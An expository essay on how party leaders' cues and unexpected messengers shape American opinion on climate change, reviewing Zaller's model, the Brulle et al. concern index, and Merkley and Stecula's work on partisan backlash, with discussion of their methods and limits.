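# Party leaders and unexpected messengers in climate opinion, and who should voice AI catastrophe warnings

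## Party cues, messengers and how their effects are measured

Public opinion about climate change in the United States divides along party lines, and political scientists have been asking since the 1990s how much of that division comes from what prominent people say. Suppose a Democratic senator, a Republican senator, a pastor and a retired general each say, without offering evidence, "Climate change will do serious damage to this country within our children's lifetimes." A churchgoing Republican might well dismiss the claim from the Democrat but consider it from her pastor, perhaps because she believes he has no reason to mislead her. She may take the Republican senator's statement as a sign of where her own party now stands, or credit the general with knowing about threats.

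The senators' statements are elite cues, public signals of where a party or its leaders stand that people use as a shortcut in forming their own opinions. *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation* (Leeper and Slothuus, 2014) describes a party cue as simple information linking a party to a policy or a candidate. A signal from the leaders of a party the listener supports is an in-group cue, and one from the leaders of a party the listener opposes is an out-group cue. The Republican senator's sentence is therefore an in-group cue to a Republican listener and an out-group cue to her Democratic neighbor. The pastor and the general hold no party office, so their words are not elite cues, although listeners may guess at their politics. All four are messengers, the people or institutions that a message comes from.

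A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message stresses, such as national security or religious duty. Its effect is easy to confuse with the messenger's, because generals tend to talk about security and pastors about care for creation. If people who see a general discuss flooded naval bases end up more worried than people who see a Democratic senator discuss polar bears, the researcher can't tell whether the speaker or the argument made the difference. To separate the two, the researcher has to attribute the same words to several speakers, have one speaker make several arguments, or preferably do both. Changing only the frame has generally had little effect. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) reviews proposals to present warming as a matter of economics, health, security or religious stewardship, and cites the sociologist Riley Dunlap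 and his colleagues, who found modest effects that rarely lasted outside a questionnaire.

### Zaller's model of opinion

John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* is the usual starting point for explaining how leaders' positions become public opinion. A classroom summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, lists its four axioms, which come down to three steps: receive, accept, sample. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. They resist messages that conflict with their political loyalties, but only when they know enough to see the conflict. A Republican who doesn't know that warming divides the parties has no partisan reason to object to a warning about it. When an interviewer calls, people average over the considerations that come to mind most easily instead of reporting a settled opinion. Recent considerations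 come to mind faster.

A message changes a person's mind only if they both hear and accept it, so the chance of persuasion is the chance of hearing it times the chance of accepting it once heard. To use invented numbers, if a Democratic leader warns about warming, a Republican who ignores politics might have a 10% chance of hearing the warning and, not knowing whose it is, an 80% chance of accepting it, which makes 8%. A Republican who follows the news loosely might have a 50% chance of each, which makes 25%. One who follows it closely might have a 90% chance of hearing the warning but a 10% chance of accepting it, which makes 9%. If Democrats at every level of attention have an 80% chance of accepting it, their chance of persuasion rises with attention, from 8% to 40% to 72%. If Republican leaders reply with the opposite message, the same arithmetic applies with the parties reversed. The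 most attentive Democrats and Republicans hear both messages, accept their own party's, and end up furthest apart.

When leaders agree, the public should move together, and people who follow politics closely should move most. Zaller (1992) gives an example in the chapter *The mainstream and polarization effects*. In 1971 Richard Nixon made a surprise announcement of wage and price controls, which commentators across the spectrum welcomed. Support among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls, hardly moved, and support in the general public rose by about 10 points. When leaders split, the public should split too. Guber applies this to global warming, on which the parties' leaders diverged in the years before the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

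Later surveys fit the prediction about attention. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people sorted by party only as they acquired information and became familiar with leaders' positions. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, found in a 2008 internet survey of registered voters that the best-informed partisans were furthest apart on government action against warming, as they were on taxes and abortion. In the best-informed quarter of that sample, 63% of people who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on warming, compared with 11% of everyone else in that quarter. It is hard to see what reasoning would connect the two opinions. Zaller considers acceptance of party cues the only plausible explanation of such patterns.

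Zaller is more cautious about causation than he was in 1992. Politicians choose positions they expect voters to reward later, so when leaders appear to move first and voters to follow, the leaders may have been anticipating the voters. Some people also change parties rather than opinions. Zaller cites work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels in which the correlation between party and opinion on abortion rose from 0.04 in 1982 to 0.36 in 1997 among the best-informed members of a long-running panel. Part of that rise came from people moving to the party that already agreed with them.

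### Shortcut or loyalty

Zaller's model is mostly about whose opinions change, and it leaves open why anyone follows a party leader. Leeper and Slothuus distinguish two explanations. The first is that people want an accurate opinion but have no time to study the subject, so they reasonably borrow the judgment of a party that shares their values. They may copy the party's position, or use its label to work out what a policy is likely to do and for whom. The second is that party is part of a person's identity, and agreeing with the party is a way of being loyal to the group. Some loyalists just conform, while others put effort into building a case for the conclusion they wanted.

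Both explanations predict that partisans will move toward their own leaders' positions, so that movement alone cannot show which is right. If cues stand in for missing knowledge, they should matter most to people who know least, and matter less once people learn what a policy contains. If loyalty is the motive, learning the facts should weaken the effect much less, and the most attached partisans should move most. Backlash, meaning movement of opinion away from the position a speaker urges, is less useful for telling the explanations apart because either can account for it. A loyalist may reject anything the other party likes, but someone sensibly using party cues as a shortcut may also think less of a policy after learning who supports it.

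The evidence partly supports the view that people use party cues as a shortcut when they know little about an issue. In an experiment on an unfamiliar issue, Kam's *Who Toes the Party Line?* found that less politically aware people relied on party cues rather than a relevant value, and that the pattern reversed as awareness rose. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* cites observational studies in which party cues had relatively large effects in low-information contests such as ballot initiatives. In Geoffrey Cohen's work on welfare policy, by contrast, party endorsements outweighed the content of the policy. The most direct test so far is Tappin and Mckay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026), which reports two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the effect of the party cue, while effortful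 thinking by itself did not. This result doesn't rule out loyalty, because some people may read policy details for signs of what their group favors, as a NOMIS Foundation summary points out.

For a distant and technical risk, the two explanations lead to much the same expectation at first, since hardly anyone can check the science and nearly everyone knows which party they prefer. The difference matters more when choosing a messenger, because a person using shortcuts should listen to any speaker who seems informed and honest, while a loyalist needs some sign that the group permits the belief.

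### Credibility and speaking against interest

A listener who cannot check a claim can still judge the person making it. Persuasion researchers usually split source credibility into expertise (is the speaker in a position to know?) and trustworthiness (would the speaker tell me honestly?). In a 1957 passage quoted by Leeper and Slothuus, the economist Anthony Downs made a similar point, that voters look for advisers who are experts, have good judgment and share their political goals. Shared goals make the adviser trustworthy, and Azrout and de Vreese make a similar link in *The moderating role of identification and campaign exposure in party cueing effects*, arguing that people who identify with a party come to see it as a credible source. The four speakers differ in both expertise and trustworthiness. The general knows about security but little about the atmosphere. The pastor has no expertise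 on the subject, but his congregation may trust him more than it trusts any senator.

Speaking against interest means taking a position that harms the speaker in some way or contradicts what the speaker's side usually says. In theory, it should add to the speaker's trustworthiness, because the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. As a hypothetical example, suppose a Democratic senator would warn about climate change with probability 0.95 if the risk were grave and 0.80 if it were not. The ratio is about 1.2, so a listener who thought there was a 50% chance of grave risk should raise that estimate to about 54%. If the probabilities for a Republican senator were 0.30 and 0.05, the ratio would be 6, and the same listener should move from 50% to about 86%. The same reasoning applies to any speaker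 whose side seldom gives such warnings.

An unexpected messenger persuades only listeners who know what the speaker's side usually says and how much dissent can hurt the speaker. The political damage can be considerable. Guber recounts that Mitt Romney was told his position was tantamount to "political suicide" after he accepted the basic science of climate change at a town hall meeting. The message can also fail because a loyal partisan may conclude that a senator who talks like the other side has joined it and no longer shares her goals, which were her reason for trusting him.

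### Three kinds of study

Time-series studies compare changes in one measure, such as quarterly poll averages, with earlier or simultaneous changes in others, such as the number of statements party leaders made. They cover real politics over many years. But a recession or a hot summer can move opinion at the same time as a speech, and researchers cannot easily rule out that the leaders were following the public.

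Survey experiments deal with that problem by randomly assigning respondents to different messages and comparing their answers. The groups are alike on average, so a difference beyond chance comes from the message. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute some of the growth in Republican climate skepticism to out-group cues from Democratic leaders. They added a survey experiment to their time series for this reason. Such experiments randomize the cue, though, and not the respondent's party. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalyzed one set of experiments and argued that they showed how people respond to endorsements, not how partisanship itself affects them.

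Survey experiments are also brief and artificial. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that in most of them, respondents read the cue and give their opinion in the same survey, often on the same page. The effect could therefore disappear within hours. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, warns that results from the usual invented stimuli may not carry over to real news, which often gives readers more detail about the policy and vaguer signals of where the parties stand. That study starts instead from a sample of 70 published articles. Zaller, summarizing research by Gabriel Lenz, writes that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it," so even a lasting change in opinion may have little effect on how people vote.

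Field experiments test a message in ordinary life, through advertising or mail, and tend to find smaller effects partly because people may ignore it. If one recipient in five reads a letter, and the letter moves those readers by 10 points, the average effect across all recipients is 2 points. The 2-point average is more useful to a campaign deciding what to spend, and the 10-point effect to a psychologist studying whether the message persuades people who read it.

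Researchers usually report effects on yes-or-no questions in percentage points, which are not the same as percent. Using two surveys from 1997 and early 1998, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) found in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* that the share of Americans who called warming extremely important to them personally rose from 9% to 11%. That is a rise of 2 percentage points, or 22 percent, so the same change looks larger when reported in percent.

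When answers are on a scale, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers in a sample are. If opinions on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a message that raises the average from 4.0 to 4.3 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the middle person among those who saw the message is then at about the 58th percentile of those who did not. On a question that splits the public near 50–50, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points.

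### The starting point in 1997

In September and early October 1997, 73% of strong Democrats and 68% of strong Republicans told Krosnick and colleagues that the world's temperature had probably been rising over the past hundred years. The question did not mention human causes.

President Bill Clinton opened his campaign for the Kyoto treaty on October 6, 1997. Television stories on warming rose from 12 in the previous three months to 224 in the next three, and many prominent Republicans voiced doubts. When researchers repeated their survey that winter, 87% of strong Democrats and 69% of strong Republicans believed warming was happening. The gap had grown from 5 points to 18, almost entirely because Democrats followed their own leaders. On whether temperatures would rise in the future, the main change was among strong Republicans, whose agreement fell from 66% to 55%.

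*American Opinion on Global Warming*, a shorter article in *Resources* by the same three researchers with marginally different figures, reports a result that seems to conflict with Zaller. The partisan gap on past temperatures grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about warming, but only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. The two findings probably concern different kinds of knowledge, since Zaller's survey measured political information, and a person can know Clinton's position without knowing anything about carbon dioxide. The subgroups were also small, because the two rounds interviewed only 688 and 725 people in all, with different people each time. Nationally, belief that warming had been happening went from 77% to 79%, so anyone looking only at that figure would have concluded that the debate had changed nothing.

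## Congressional signals and national concern about climate change

After the Kyoto debate, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. Scientists' views hardly changed in those years, so their findings can't easily explain both the rise and the fall. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, compared the effects of weather, science, news coverage, advocacy, the economy and Congress. They concluded that signals from Congress mattered most, followed by the economy.

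### The Climate Change Threat Index

No pollster asked the same question every three months, so the three sociologists first had to build a measure of climate concern. They gathered 74 national surveys that six polling organizations conducted from 2002 to 2010, covering 14 questions and 84,086 respondents in total. They then used a method that the political scientist James Stimson developed for tracking the public mood to combine the answers into a quarterly series, the Climate Change Threat Index.

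Stimson's method compares responses to a poll question only with earlier and later responses to the same question. In an invented example, one pollster asks whether people worry a great deal about warming and gets 40% in winter and 44% in spring. Another asks whether warming is a serious problem and gets 60% in spring and 66% in summer. Averaging each season's polls would give 40, 52 and 66, but most of that rise comes from the change in wording. Stimson's method uses the ratio between successive results for each question. Both ratios are 1.1, so an index that starts at 40 in winter rises to 44 in spring and 48.4 in summer. When several questions cover the same two quarters, the method averages their ratios, giving more weight to questions that tend to move with the rest.

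The index corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who see climate change as a serious threat. According to an Ohio State University release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012), it stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, rose to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in the second quarter of 2009, around the time of the House debate on the Waxman–Markey bill to limit emissions, then returned to its earlier level and stayed there through 2010.

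Jon Krosnick, who had run the 1997 surveys, praised the study but told the climate blogger Joe Romm that he had doubts about the index, in *"Exciting" Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*. He said the small quarterly changes were not statistically significant, and that the index's yearly average fell only from about 52 in 2007 to 46 in 2009. His own surveys showed a similar fall over those two years, from 84% to 75%. He also objected that the index combined questions about personal risk, national risk and whether the news exaggerates the problem, so he was unsure what it measured and whether other questions would have given different results.

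Brulle agreed that the merging of questions needed more work, but replied that the answers moved together closely enough for the index to account for about 80% of their variance. That is decent evidence of a common trend, but it doesn't settle Krosnick's second worry, because answers to different questions can share a trend and still respond differently to a senator's speech or a job loss.

### What moved the index

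The researchers then looked for measures that rose and fell with the index. *Robert Brulle*, a Solving for Pattern blog post on the study, reproduces their list.

| Group | Quarterly measures |
|---|---|
| Extreme weather | A federal index of climate extremes; share of the country with unusually high temperatures; extreme one-day rainfall; severe drought |
| Scientific information | Climate articles in the journal *Science*; stories in 15 popular science magazines; release of major scientific assessments |
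| Media coverage | A single count of stories on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news, in the *New York Times*, and in *Newsweek*, *Time* and *U.S. News & World Report* |
| Advocacy | Stories in 12 environmental magazines; stories in six conservative magazines; *New York Times* mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* |
| Elite cues | Press statements by Democrats and Republicans in Congress; House and Senate roll-call votes on climate bills, as scored by the League of Conservation Voters; number of congressional hearings |
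| Controls | Unemployment; gross domestic product (GDP); US war deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan; price of oil |

The two elite cues with the strongest effects were statements by Democrats in Congress calling for action, which raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills, which lowered it. Concern also rose when more Republicans voted for such bills. Democratic votes had no significant effect, according to a *Washington Post* report on the paper relayed in *Why the Politics of Climate Change Matter* (Nettler, 2012), probably because Democrats voted much the same way throughout. A regression can't estimate the effect of something that barely changes, so we can't conclude much from this result about whether steady Democratic support kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been.

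The economy came next, with concern lower when unemployment was higher and greater when GDP was higher. War deaths lowered concern. None of the weather measures had a significant effect. The researchers also tried a count of major hurricanes but dropped it because its estimated effect was negative and it overlapped with the other weather measures.

The study found that scientific information had a minimal effect on concern. Brulle told the PBS program *Frontline* that the supply of information had gone "up and up and up" while concern rose and fell. Articles in *Science* had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising given how few people read it. An article in a popular science magazine was associated with a rise of 0.2 points in the index. The release of a major assessment was associated with a rise of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the distance between the index's low and its peak, although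 this estimate only just reached the looser 10% threshold for significance. The study's finding is therefore partly due to how rarely major assessments come out and how imprecisely nine years of data can measure their effect.

Media coverage alone accounted for almost half the variance in the index, but the researchers found that coverage was itself largely a product of elite cues and the economy. Concern was high only while heavy coverage coincided with active statements from political leaders, and it dropped quickly when both declined. Mentions of Gore's film were associated with a large rise in concern, and the study classifies them as advocacy. Romm would have preferred to classify the film as science. Krosnick replied that the choice depends on whether the film's substance mattered or the fact that a politician delivered it. Gore had been the Democratic nominee for president in 2000,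 so one could equally call the film an elite cue, in which case the study understates how much leaders mattered.

The analysis explained nearly 80% of the variance in national concern. (Brulle's 80% is a separate figure for how well the index summarized the survey questions.) In their policy brief *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) called partisan statements the largest single factor and wrote that they had assessed the "causal impact" of each influence.

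### What members of Congress were saying

Counts of statements and votes leave out most of what voters might have heard. For *'Time to Wake Up'*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) collected all 2,727 House and Senate floor speeches in the *Congressional Record* from 1996 to 2015 that used "climate change," "global warming" or "greenhouse gas" at least twice. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 18 topics, and the researchers read each topic's 50 most typical speeches before naming it.

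The parties used similar language in 1996 but diverged over the next two decades. Democrats talked increasingly about extreme weather, public health and the jobs that clean energy would create. Republicans talked more about the cost of cap-and-trade (a limit on emissions with permits that companies can buy and sell), international treaties, energy production and doubts about the science. The main exception was melting ice and rising seas, which a few Republicans also discussed, most prominently Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, a state with a lot of eroding coastline.

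Republicans also changed how they expressed doubt. In 2007 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma cited new studies to argue that the scientific case for alarm was collapsing. After 2009 more Republicans told stories instead. John Carter of Texas recalled a round of golf in Lubbock in the 1960s when the temperature fell from about 90 degrees to 20 after a dust storm and a rain of mud, and asked whether that climate change was George W. Bush's fault too. Guber and colleagues expect such anecdotes to be more persuasive and harder to rebut than the Democrats' appeals to evidence. They base this on earlier research on persuasion and did not test the speeches on an audience.

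A count of speeches can also make a party look more vocal than it is. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, gave 139 of the speeches, or 5%. In April 2012 he began speaking on climate every week the Senate sat, and from then on he gave about a third of Senate Democrats' climate speeches.

The timing of the speeches fits the 2012 study in one respect. The busiest week of speeches in the period came in early June 2008, when the Senate took up the Lieberman–Warner cap-and-trade bill. Concern was already falling, so more talk in Congress did not always go with more concern. Most of the talk that week was hostile, with Republicans attacking the bill while Democrats stayed largely silent. Gasoline was approaching $4 a gallon, and Democrats were reluctant to defend a bill that would raise energy costs. A voter following the debate would have heard few Democratic leaders warn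 about the climate.

### From Congress to the news to the public

Few people watch floor speeches or read press releases, so most signals from Congress have to reach the public through the news. Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, tested that route with a path model, extending the data to 2013. The model estimates several equations together, including one that relates media coverage to leaders' actions and the economy, and another that relates public concern to coverage, leaders' actions and the model's other variables. In an invented example, if a one-standard-deviation rise in leaders' statements increases coverage by 0.5 standard deviations, and a one-standard-deviation rise in coverage increases concern by 0.4, then leaders' statements increase concern through the news by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the statements also have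 a direct effect of 0.3, the total effect is 0.5.

The results again showed that leaders and the economy drove media coverage, and that coverage influenced concern. Elite cues, advocacy and the economy also affected concern, while scientific information had no effect. *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*, a summary of University of Michigan research, offers some outside support for the link between leaders and coverage. Over three decades, politicians and other partisan voices came to dominate climate coverage, and their messages grew further apart.

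A path model can't establish the direction of causation. The researchers choose the directions in advance, and the model estimates how strong each effect would be if those choices were right. The study also isn't an independent replication, since it covers the whole of the earlier period and adds only a few years.

The two studies have different results for weather, which influenced concern in the path model but had no effect in the 2012 study. The extra years may explain the difference. Romm had complained that the original study stopped in 2010, just as the United States was going through two years of record-breaking extremes. The effect may also be weak enough to appear or disappear depending on the other measures in the model. Either way, the 2012 finding that weather has no effect on national opinion is less secure than the finding about leaders, which appears in both studies.

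### Whether Congress caused the changes

Nine years of quarterly data give only 36 observations, and there are about twenty predictors, counting each party's statements and votes separately. In a sample this small, even useless predictors explain some of the variance. If the quarters were independent, ten columns of random numbers would explain about 29% of it on average, and twenty columns about 57%. Brulle and colleagues reduced this problem by testing some groups of predictors in separate models, but the figure of nearly 80% is still less impressive than it looks.

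Concern in one quarter also depends heavily on concern in the quarter before, and two slow-moving series can match for a while by chance. When the researchers added the previous quarter's index to their models to check for carryover, every other predictor lost statistical significance, including the elite cues.

They defend leaving that term out by citing the political scientist Christopher Achen, who showed that adding it can wrongly shrink the estimated effects of other predictors when those predictors have trends of their own, as these did. They also cite work by Luke Keele and Nathan Kelly on the bias the term can introduce when a series is stationary, meaning that it varies around a stable level instead of drifting. Two standard tests indicated that the index was stationary. This is a reasonable argument for how the check could have hidden a real effect, but the result would look the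 same if leaders had no effect and concern simply persisted from one quarter to the next.

Zaller's caution that leaders may be anticipating voters applies here too. In 2006 and 2007, John McCain and other prominent Republican senators were working with Democrats on climate legislation, and they may have felt free to do so because public concern was rising. Guber and colleagues warn that focusing on speeches biases researchers toward finding that elites drive the conversation. Brulle and Jenkins answer in their brief that public opinion does not dictate what Congress does on a complex problem. They get some support from a survey, cited by Guber and colleagues, in which Republican members' offices held "wildly inaccurate" views of what their constituents wanted on climate policy. That makes it harder to believe that the members were tracking quarterly changes in concern, though they could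 still have been responding to an opinion they misjudged.

The recession is the most obvious shared cause. Republican votes against environmental bills increased from 2008 and reached a record in 2010, while unemployment rose and GDP fell. The study controls for both economic measures, but its nine years contain only one severe recession, which coincided with the increase in these votes. This makes it hard to separate their effects on the fall in concern. Fuel prices pose a similar difficulty, because expensive gasoline could have worried voters and quieted Democratic leaders at the same time, though the model does include the price of oil. It has no measure of "Climategate," the late-2009 scandal over leaked emails between climate scientists, which might have shaken public confidence even if Republicans in Congress had not seized on it.

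According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What Drives Public Opinion About Climate Change?* (2012), the researchers acknowledged that the study also leaves out cable news, talk radio, comedy programs, protests and advertising. If Fox News and Republican senators became more hostile in the same months, the model's estimate of the senators' effect would include the effect of Fox News.

In 2017, Carmichael and Brulle made more cautious claims than those in the 2012 brief. Their sample had grown to 52 quarters, but they still considered this too few for robust conclusions about causation and called their findings initial and tentative. They warned that the full model probably had too many predictors for its data, and suggested adding other countries because more American polls would take years to accumulate.

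### One index for each party

The national index can also hide movement within the parties, as it did in 1997, and more years of data would not fix this. Opposite movements of equal size would cancel out. By the end of the 2000s, the parties were far enough apart for this to matter. Guber's earlier comparison of Gallup polls found Americans more polarized on the environment than on any other political topic in the series.

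The 2012 study did not separate Democrats from Republicans, so it could find that Gore's film raised average concern, but not whether it widened the gap between them. Brulle told Romm that the study should "close down forever" the idea that Gore had polarized the issue. The Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* correctly objected that the study makes no particular claim about the film and polarization.

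*The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) applied Stimson's method to 145 polls from 2001 to 2014 and built a separate index for each party. Over that period, Democrats grew more concerned and Republicans less. In Gallup's 1989 poll, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried at least a fair amount about warming. By 2016 the figures were 84% and 40%.

The researchers then tested how each index responded to coverage in particular outlets, and to science, weather and the economy. This time they treated the series as drifting over time and analyzed changes from quarter to quarter, a stricter test than the 2012 study had used. The table shows some of their results in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 for a news outlet means that concern rose by half a standard deviation when the outlet's climate stories increased by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant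 results.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | +0.59* | +0.11 |
| *Wall Street Journal* stories | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| ABC, CBS and NBC stories | +0.11 | +0.74* |
| PBS stories | +0.54* | −0.74* |
| CNN stories | +0.16 | +0.32* |
| Fox News stories | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| *The Colbert Report* and *The Daily Show* | +0.24 | −0.36* |
| Rush Limbaugh's radio show | +0.39* | −0.24* |
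| NPR stories | +0.51* | +0.25 |
| Popular science magazines | +0.42* | −0.01 |
| Extreme weather | −0.08 | −0.43* |
| GDP | +0.68* | −0.13 |
| Unemployment | −0.13 | −0.63* |

The clearest pattern was that Republican concern fell and Democratic concern rose when Limbaugh, a conservative who told his listeners that warming was a hoax, spent more time on climate. The researchers read this as an echo chamber among Republicans and a backlash among Democrats. They suggest that Republicans responded well to the three broadcast networks and CNN because those outlets seemed less partisan. They had not predicted this explanation and offer it only as plausible.

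Other results fit the explanation poorly. Fox News had no measurable relation to Republican concern. The equal and opposite figures for PBS and the other networks look suspicious, because all of them cover the same events, and a regression can produce large offsetting estimates when two measures rise and fall together. The study counts stories rather than viewers, so it can't show that the Republicans who became less concerned had ever watched *The Daily Show*. Carmichael and colleagues concede that they had too little data to test all the factors in one model, so it's unclear whether media coverage would still matter after accounting for the economy. For Republicans, the economic measures alone explained 52% of the variation in concern, more than twice as much as any group of news outlets.

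None of these models includes congressional statements or votes, so they don't show whether the 2012 finding that Democratic statements raised national concern holds within each party. Concern may have risen only among Democrats, especially since Merkley and Stecula found that cues from Democratic leaders were associated with more skepticism among Republicans.

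## Backlash when the other party's leaders speak

If Republicans become more doubtful when Democratic leaders warn about the climate, those warnings could raise average concern and also widen the gap between the parties. Merkley and Stecula argue that this kind of backlash helped make Republicans more skeptical from the 1990s on.

The more familiar explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt. The two political scientists weighed these explanations in a 2018 article, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?*, and in a later essay for an exchange introduced by the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. They see little evidence that the misinformation campaign directly reached or meaningfully influenced the public. By their count, people who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25% of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014.

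George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that a quarter of the coverage is still a lot. He also objected to treating every mention as equal, because a confident performer with a good story is more persuasive than a nervous scientist who qualifies everything.

### Counting party cues in the news

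Merkley and Stecula used automated text analysis to measure how much of the climate coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* carried messages from Democratic and Republican leaders. This measure is probably closer to what voters heard than the 2012 study's count of congressional press statements.

Ninety-seven percent of the Democratic messages supported the scientific consensus, so a Democrat who appeared in a climate story was almost always giving a warning. Republican messages were mixed because politicians such as McCain and Inhofe disagreed, and the researchers had to separate the hostile ones from the rest.

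This difference could explain why a cue from the other party would matter so much. A Republican voter who wanted to follow her party in 2007 had no clear position to copy, but she could easily see where the Democrats stood. If she generally disagreed with them about government, she might reasonably have guessed that she would disagree with them about climate change too.

One weakness is that many Republicans never read either newspaper. Large newspapers influence what other outlets cover, and Merkley and Stecula cite research on how the *Times* affects the network evening news, but Republicans were also hearing from other sources. A professional climate denier told Marshall that while environmentalists were busy writing reports, his side was "all across conservative talk radio. Day and night." If Rush Limbaugh attacked Democratic proposals whenever they were in the news, a study that measured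 only newspapers would attribute some of his influence to the Democrats.

### Whether the cues came before the skepticism

The researchers combined nearly 200 polls into quarterly measures of skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and yearly measures for 1986 to 2014. They then tested for Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if adding its past values improves predictions based on the other series' past values alone.

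In the simplest version, the researcher starts by predicting this quarter's skepticism from last quarter's skepticism alone. The next step is to add last quarter's Democratic cues to the equation:

skepticism now = a + b × skepticism last quarter + c × Democratic cues last quarter + error

If c is reliably different from zero, the cues help predict future skepticism even after accounting for past skepticism. The researcher can then swap the two series to check whether skepticism predicts later cues, as we would expect if politicians were following the public.

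This test is more demanding than the main models of the 2012 study, which left out the previous quarter's concern. But it only tests prediction, and something else could cause both the cues and the skepticism. Suppose Democrats announce a climate bill, newspapers quote them that month, and an industry group advertises against the bill for the next three months. Democratic cues would then predict a rise in skepticism even if the advertising caused the entire rise.

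When Democratic cues rose by 10 percentage points as a share of coverage, Republican skepticism rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The same rise in hostile Republican cues went with an increase of about 0.4 standard deviations. The data are quarterly averages, so a standard deviation here measures how much Republican skepticism varied over time. These figures are not comparable to effects in survey experiments, where a standard deviation measures how much answers varied among individuals.

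Cues from both parties were associated with more Republican skepticism, and the estimate for hostile Republican cues is slightly larger. Merkley and Stecula emphasize the Democrats' role, but the two estimates alone aren't enough to tell which party contributed more over the period, because that also depends on how much each kind of cue increased.

The results for the public as a whole were in the same direction but had higher p-values, so chance could more easily have produced them. The samples are also small, with 56 quarters over fourteen years in one series and 29 yearly observations in the longer one, so a few unusual periods, such as the 2008 recession, could strongly influence the estimates.

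### The 2019 experiment

Merkley and Stecula ran their survey experiment in 2019 with 2,970 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The experiment had six conditions and compared people who saw no party cue with people who saw a Democratic cue, a hostile Republican cue, both of these, or a supportive Republican cue.

Strong Republicans became more skeptical after a cue from either party. On a scale from 0 to 1, their skepticism rose by 0.06 after the Democratic cue alone, by 0.06 after the hostile Republican cue alone, and by 0.09 after both.

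The combined effect is smaller than 0.12, the sum of the separate effects, perhaps because the two cues convey much the same information. By 2019, a strong Republican who heard a Democrat warn about the climate could work out what Republican leaders thought without being told. The Democratic cue may have worked mainly by reminding people of their own party's position rather than through dislike of Democrats, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

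A supportive Republican cue removed the polarizing effect, but it did not make strong Republicans less skeptical than they would have been with no cue. This is disappointing for anyone hoping that a Republican who accepts the science can win over the rest of the party, although one short message is a weak test of that.

The sample and timing also limit what we can conclude. If the six groups were equal, each had about 495 people, and only some of those were strong Republicans, so the estimates for strong Republicans rest on far fewer people than the full sample. People who do paid tasks online also differ from the average Republican voter. By 2019 respondents had been hearing about the partisan divide for two decades, so the experiment measured how strong Republicans reacted to one more reminder of it. They might have reacted quite differently in 1997.

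### The conflict with the 2012 study

Brulle and colleagues had found that statements by congressional Democrats raised national concern. The two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about the same politicians in overlapping years.

| | Brulle and colleagues | Merkley and Stecula |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion measured | How serious a threat people think climate change is | Doubt about climate change |
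| Democratic cue | Press statements by members of Congress calling for action | Messages from party leaders in two newspapers |
| Period | 2002–2010, by quarter | 2001–2014 by quarter; 1986–2014 by year |
| Population | Whole public | Whole public, and Republicans separately |
| When Democratic cues increased | Concern rose | Skepticism rose |

The studies conflict partly because they cover different populations. Suppose that 35% of the public are Democrats, 35% independents and 30% Republicans, and that a month of Democratic speeches raises concern by 4 points among Democrats and 1 point among independents but lowers it by 3 points among Republicans. National concern then rises by about 0.9 points. A national study would correctly report that the speeches raised concern, and a study of Republicans would correctly report a backlash.

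This can't be the full explanation, because Merkley and Stecula's weaker results for the whole public also pointed toward more skepticism. Concern and skepticism may both have risen. Heavy coverage of a climate bill could make slightly worried people very worried while turning people with no opinion into skeptics. But the two measures overlap, since the 2012 index's questions about exaggeration in the news are close to questions about skepticism.

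The period studied may also matter. Merkley and Stecula's quarterly series includes four more years after 2010, when the parties were further apart than in 2006 and 2007. Democratic warnings might have raised concern while some Republican senators still backed climate bills, then caused a backlash once those senators stopped. That would fit the experiment's finding that a supportive Republican cue removes the polarizing effect. Neither study tested this directly, and the two studies overlap for nine of the fourteen years.

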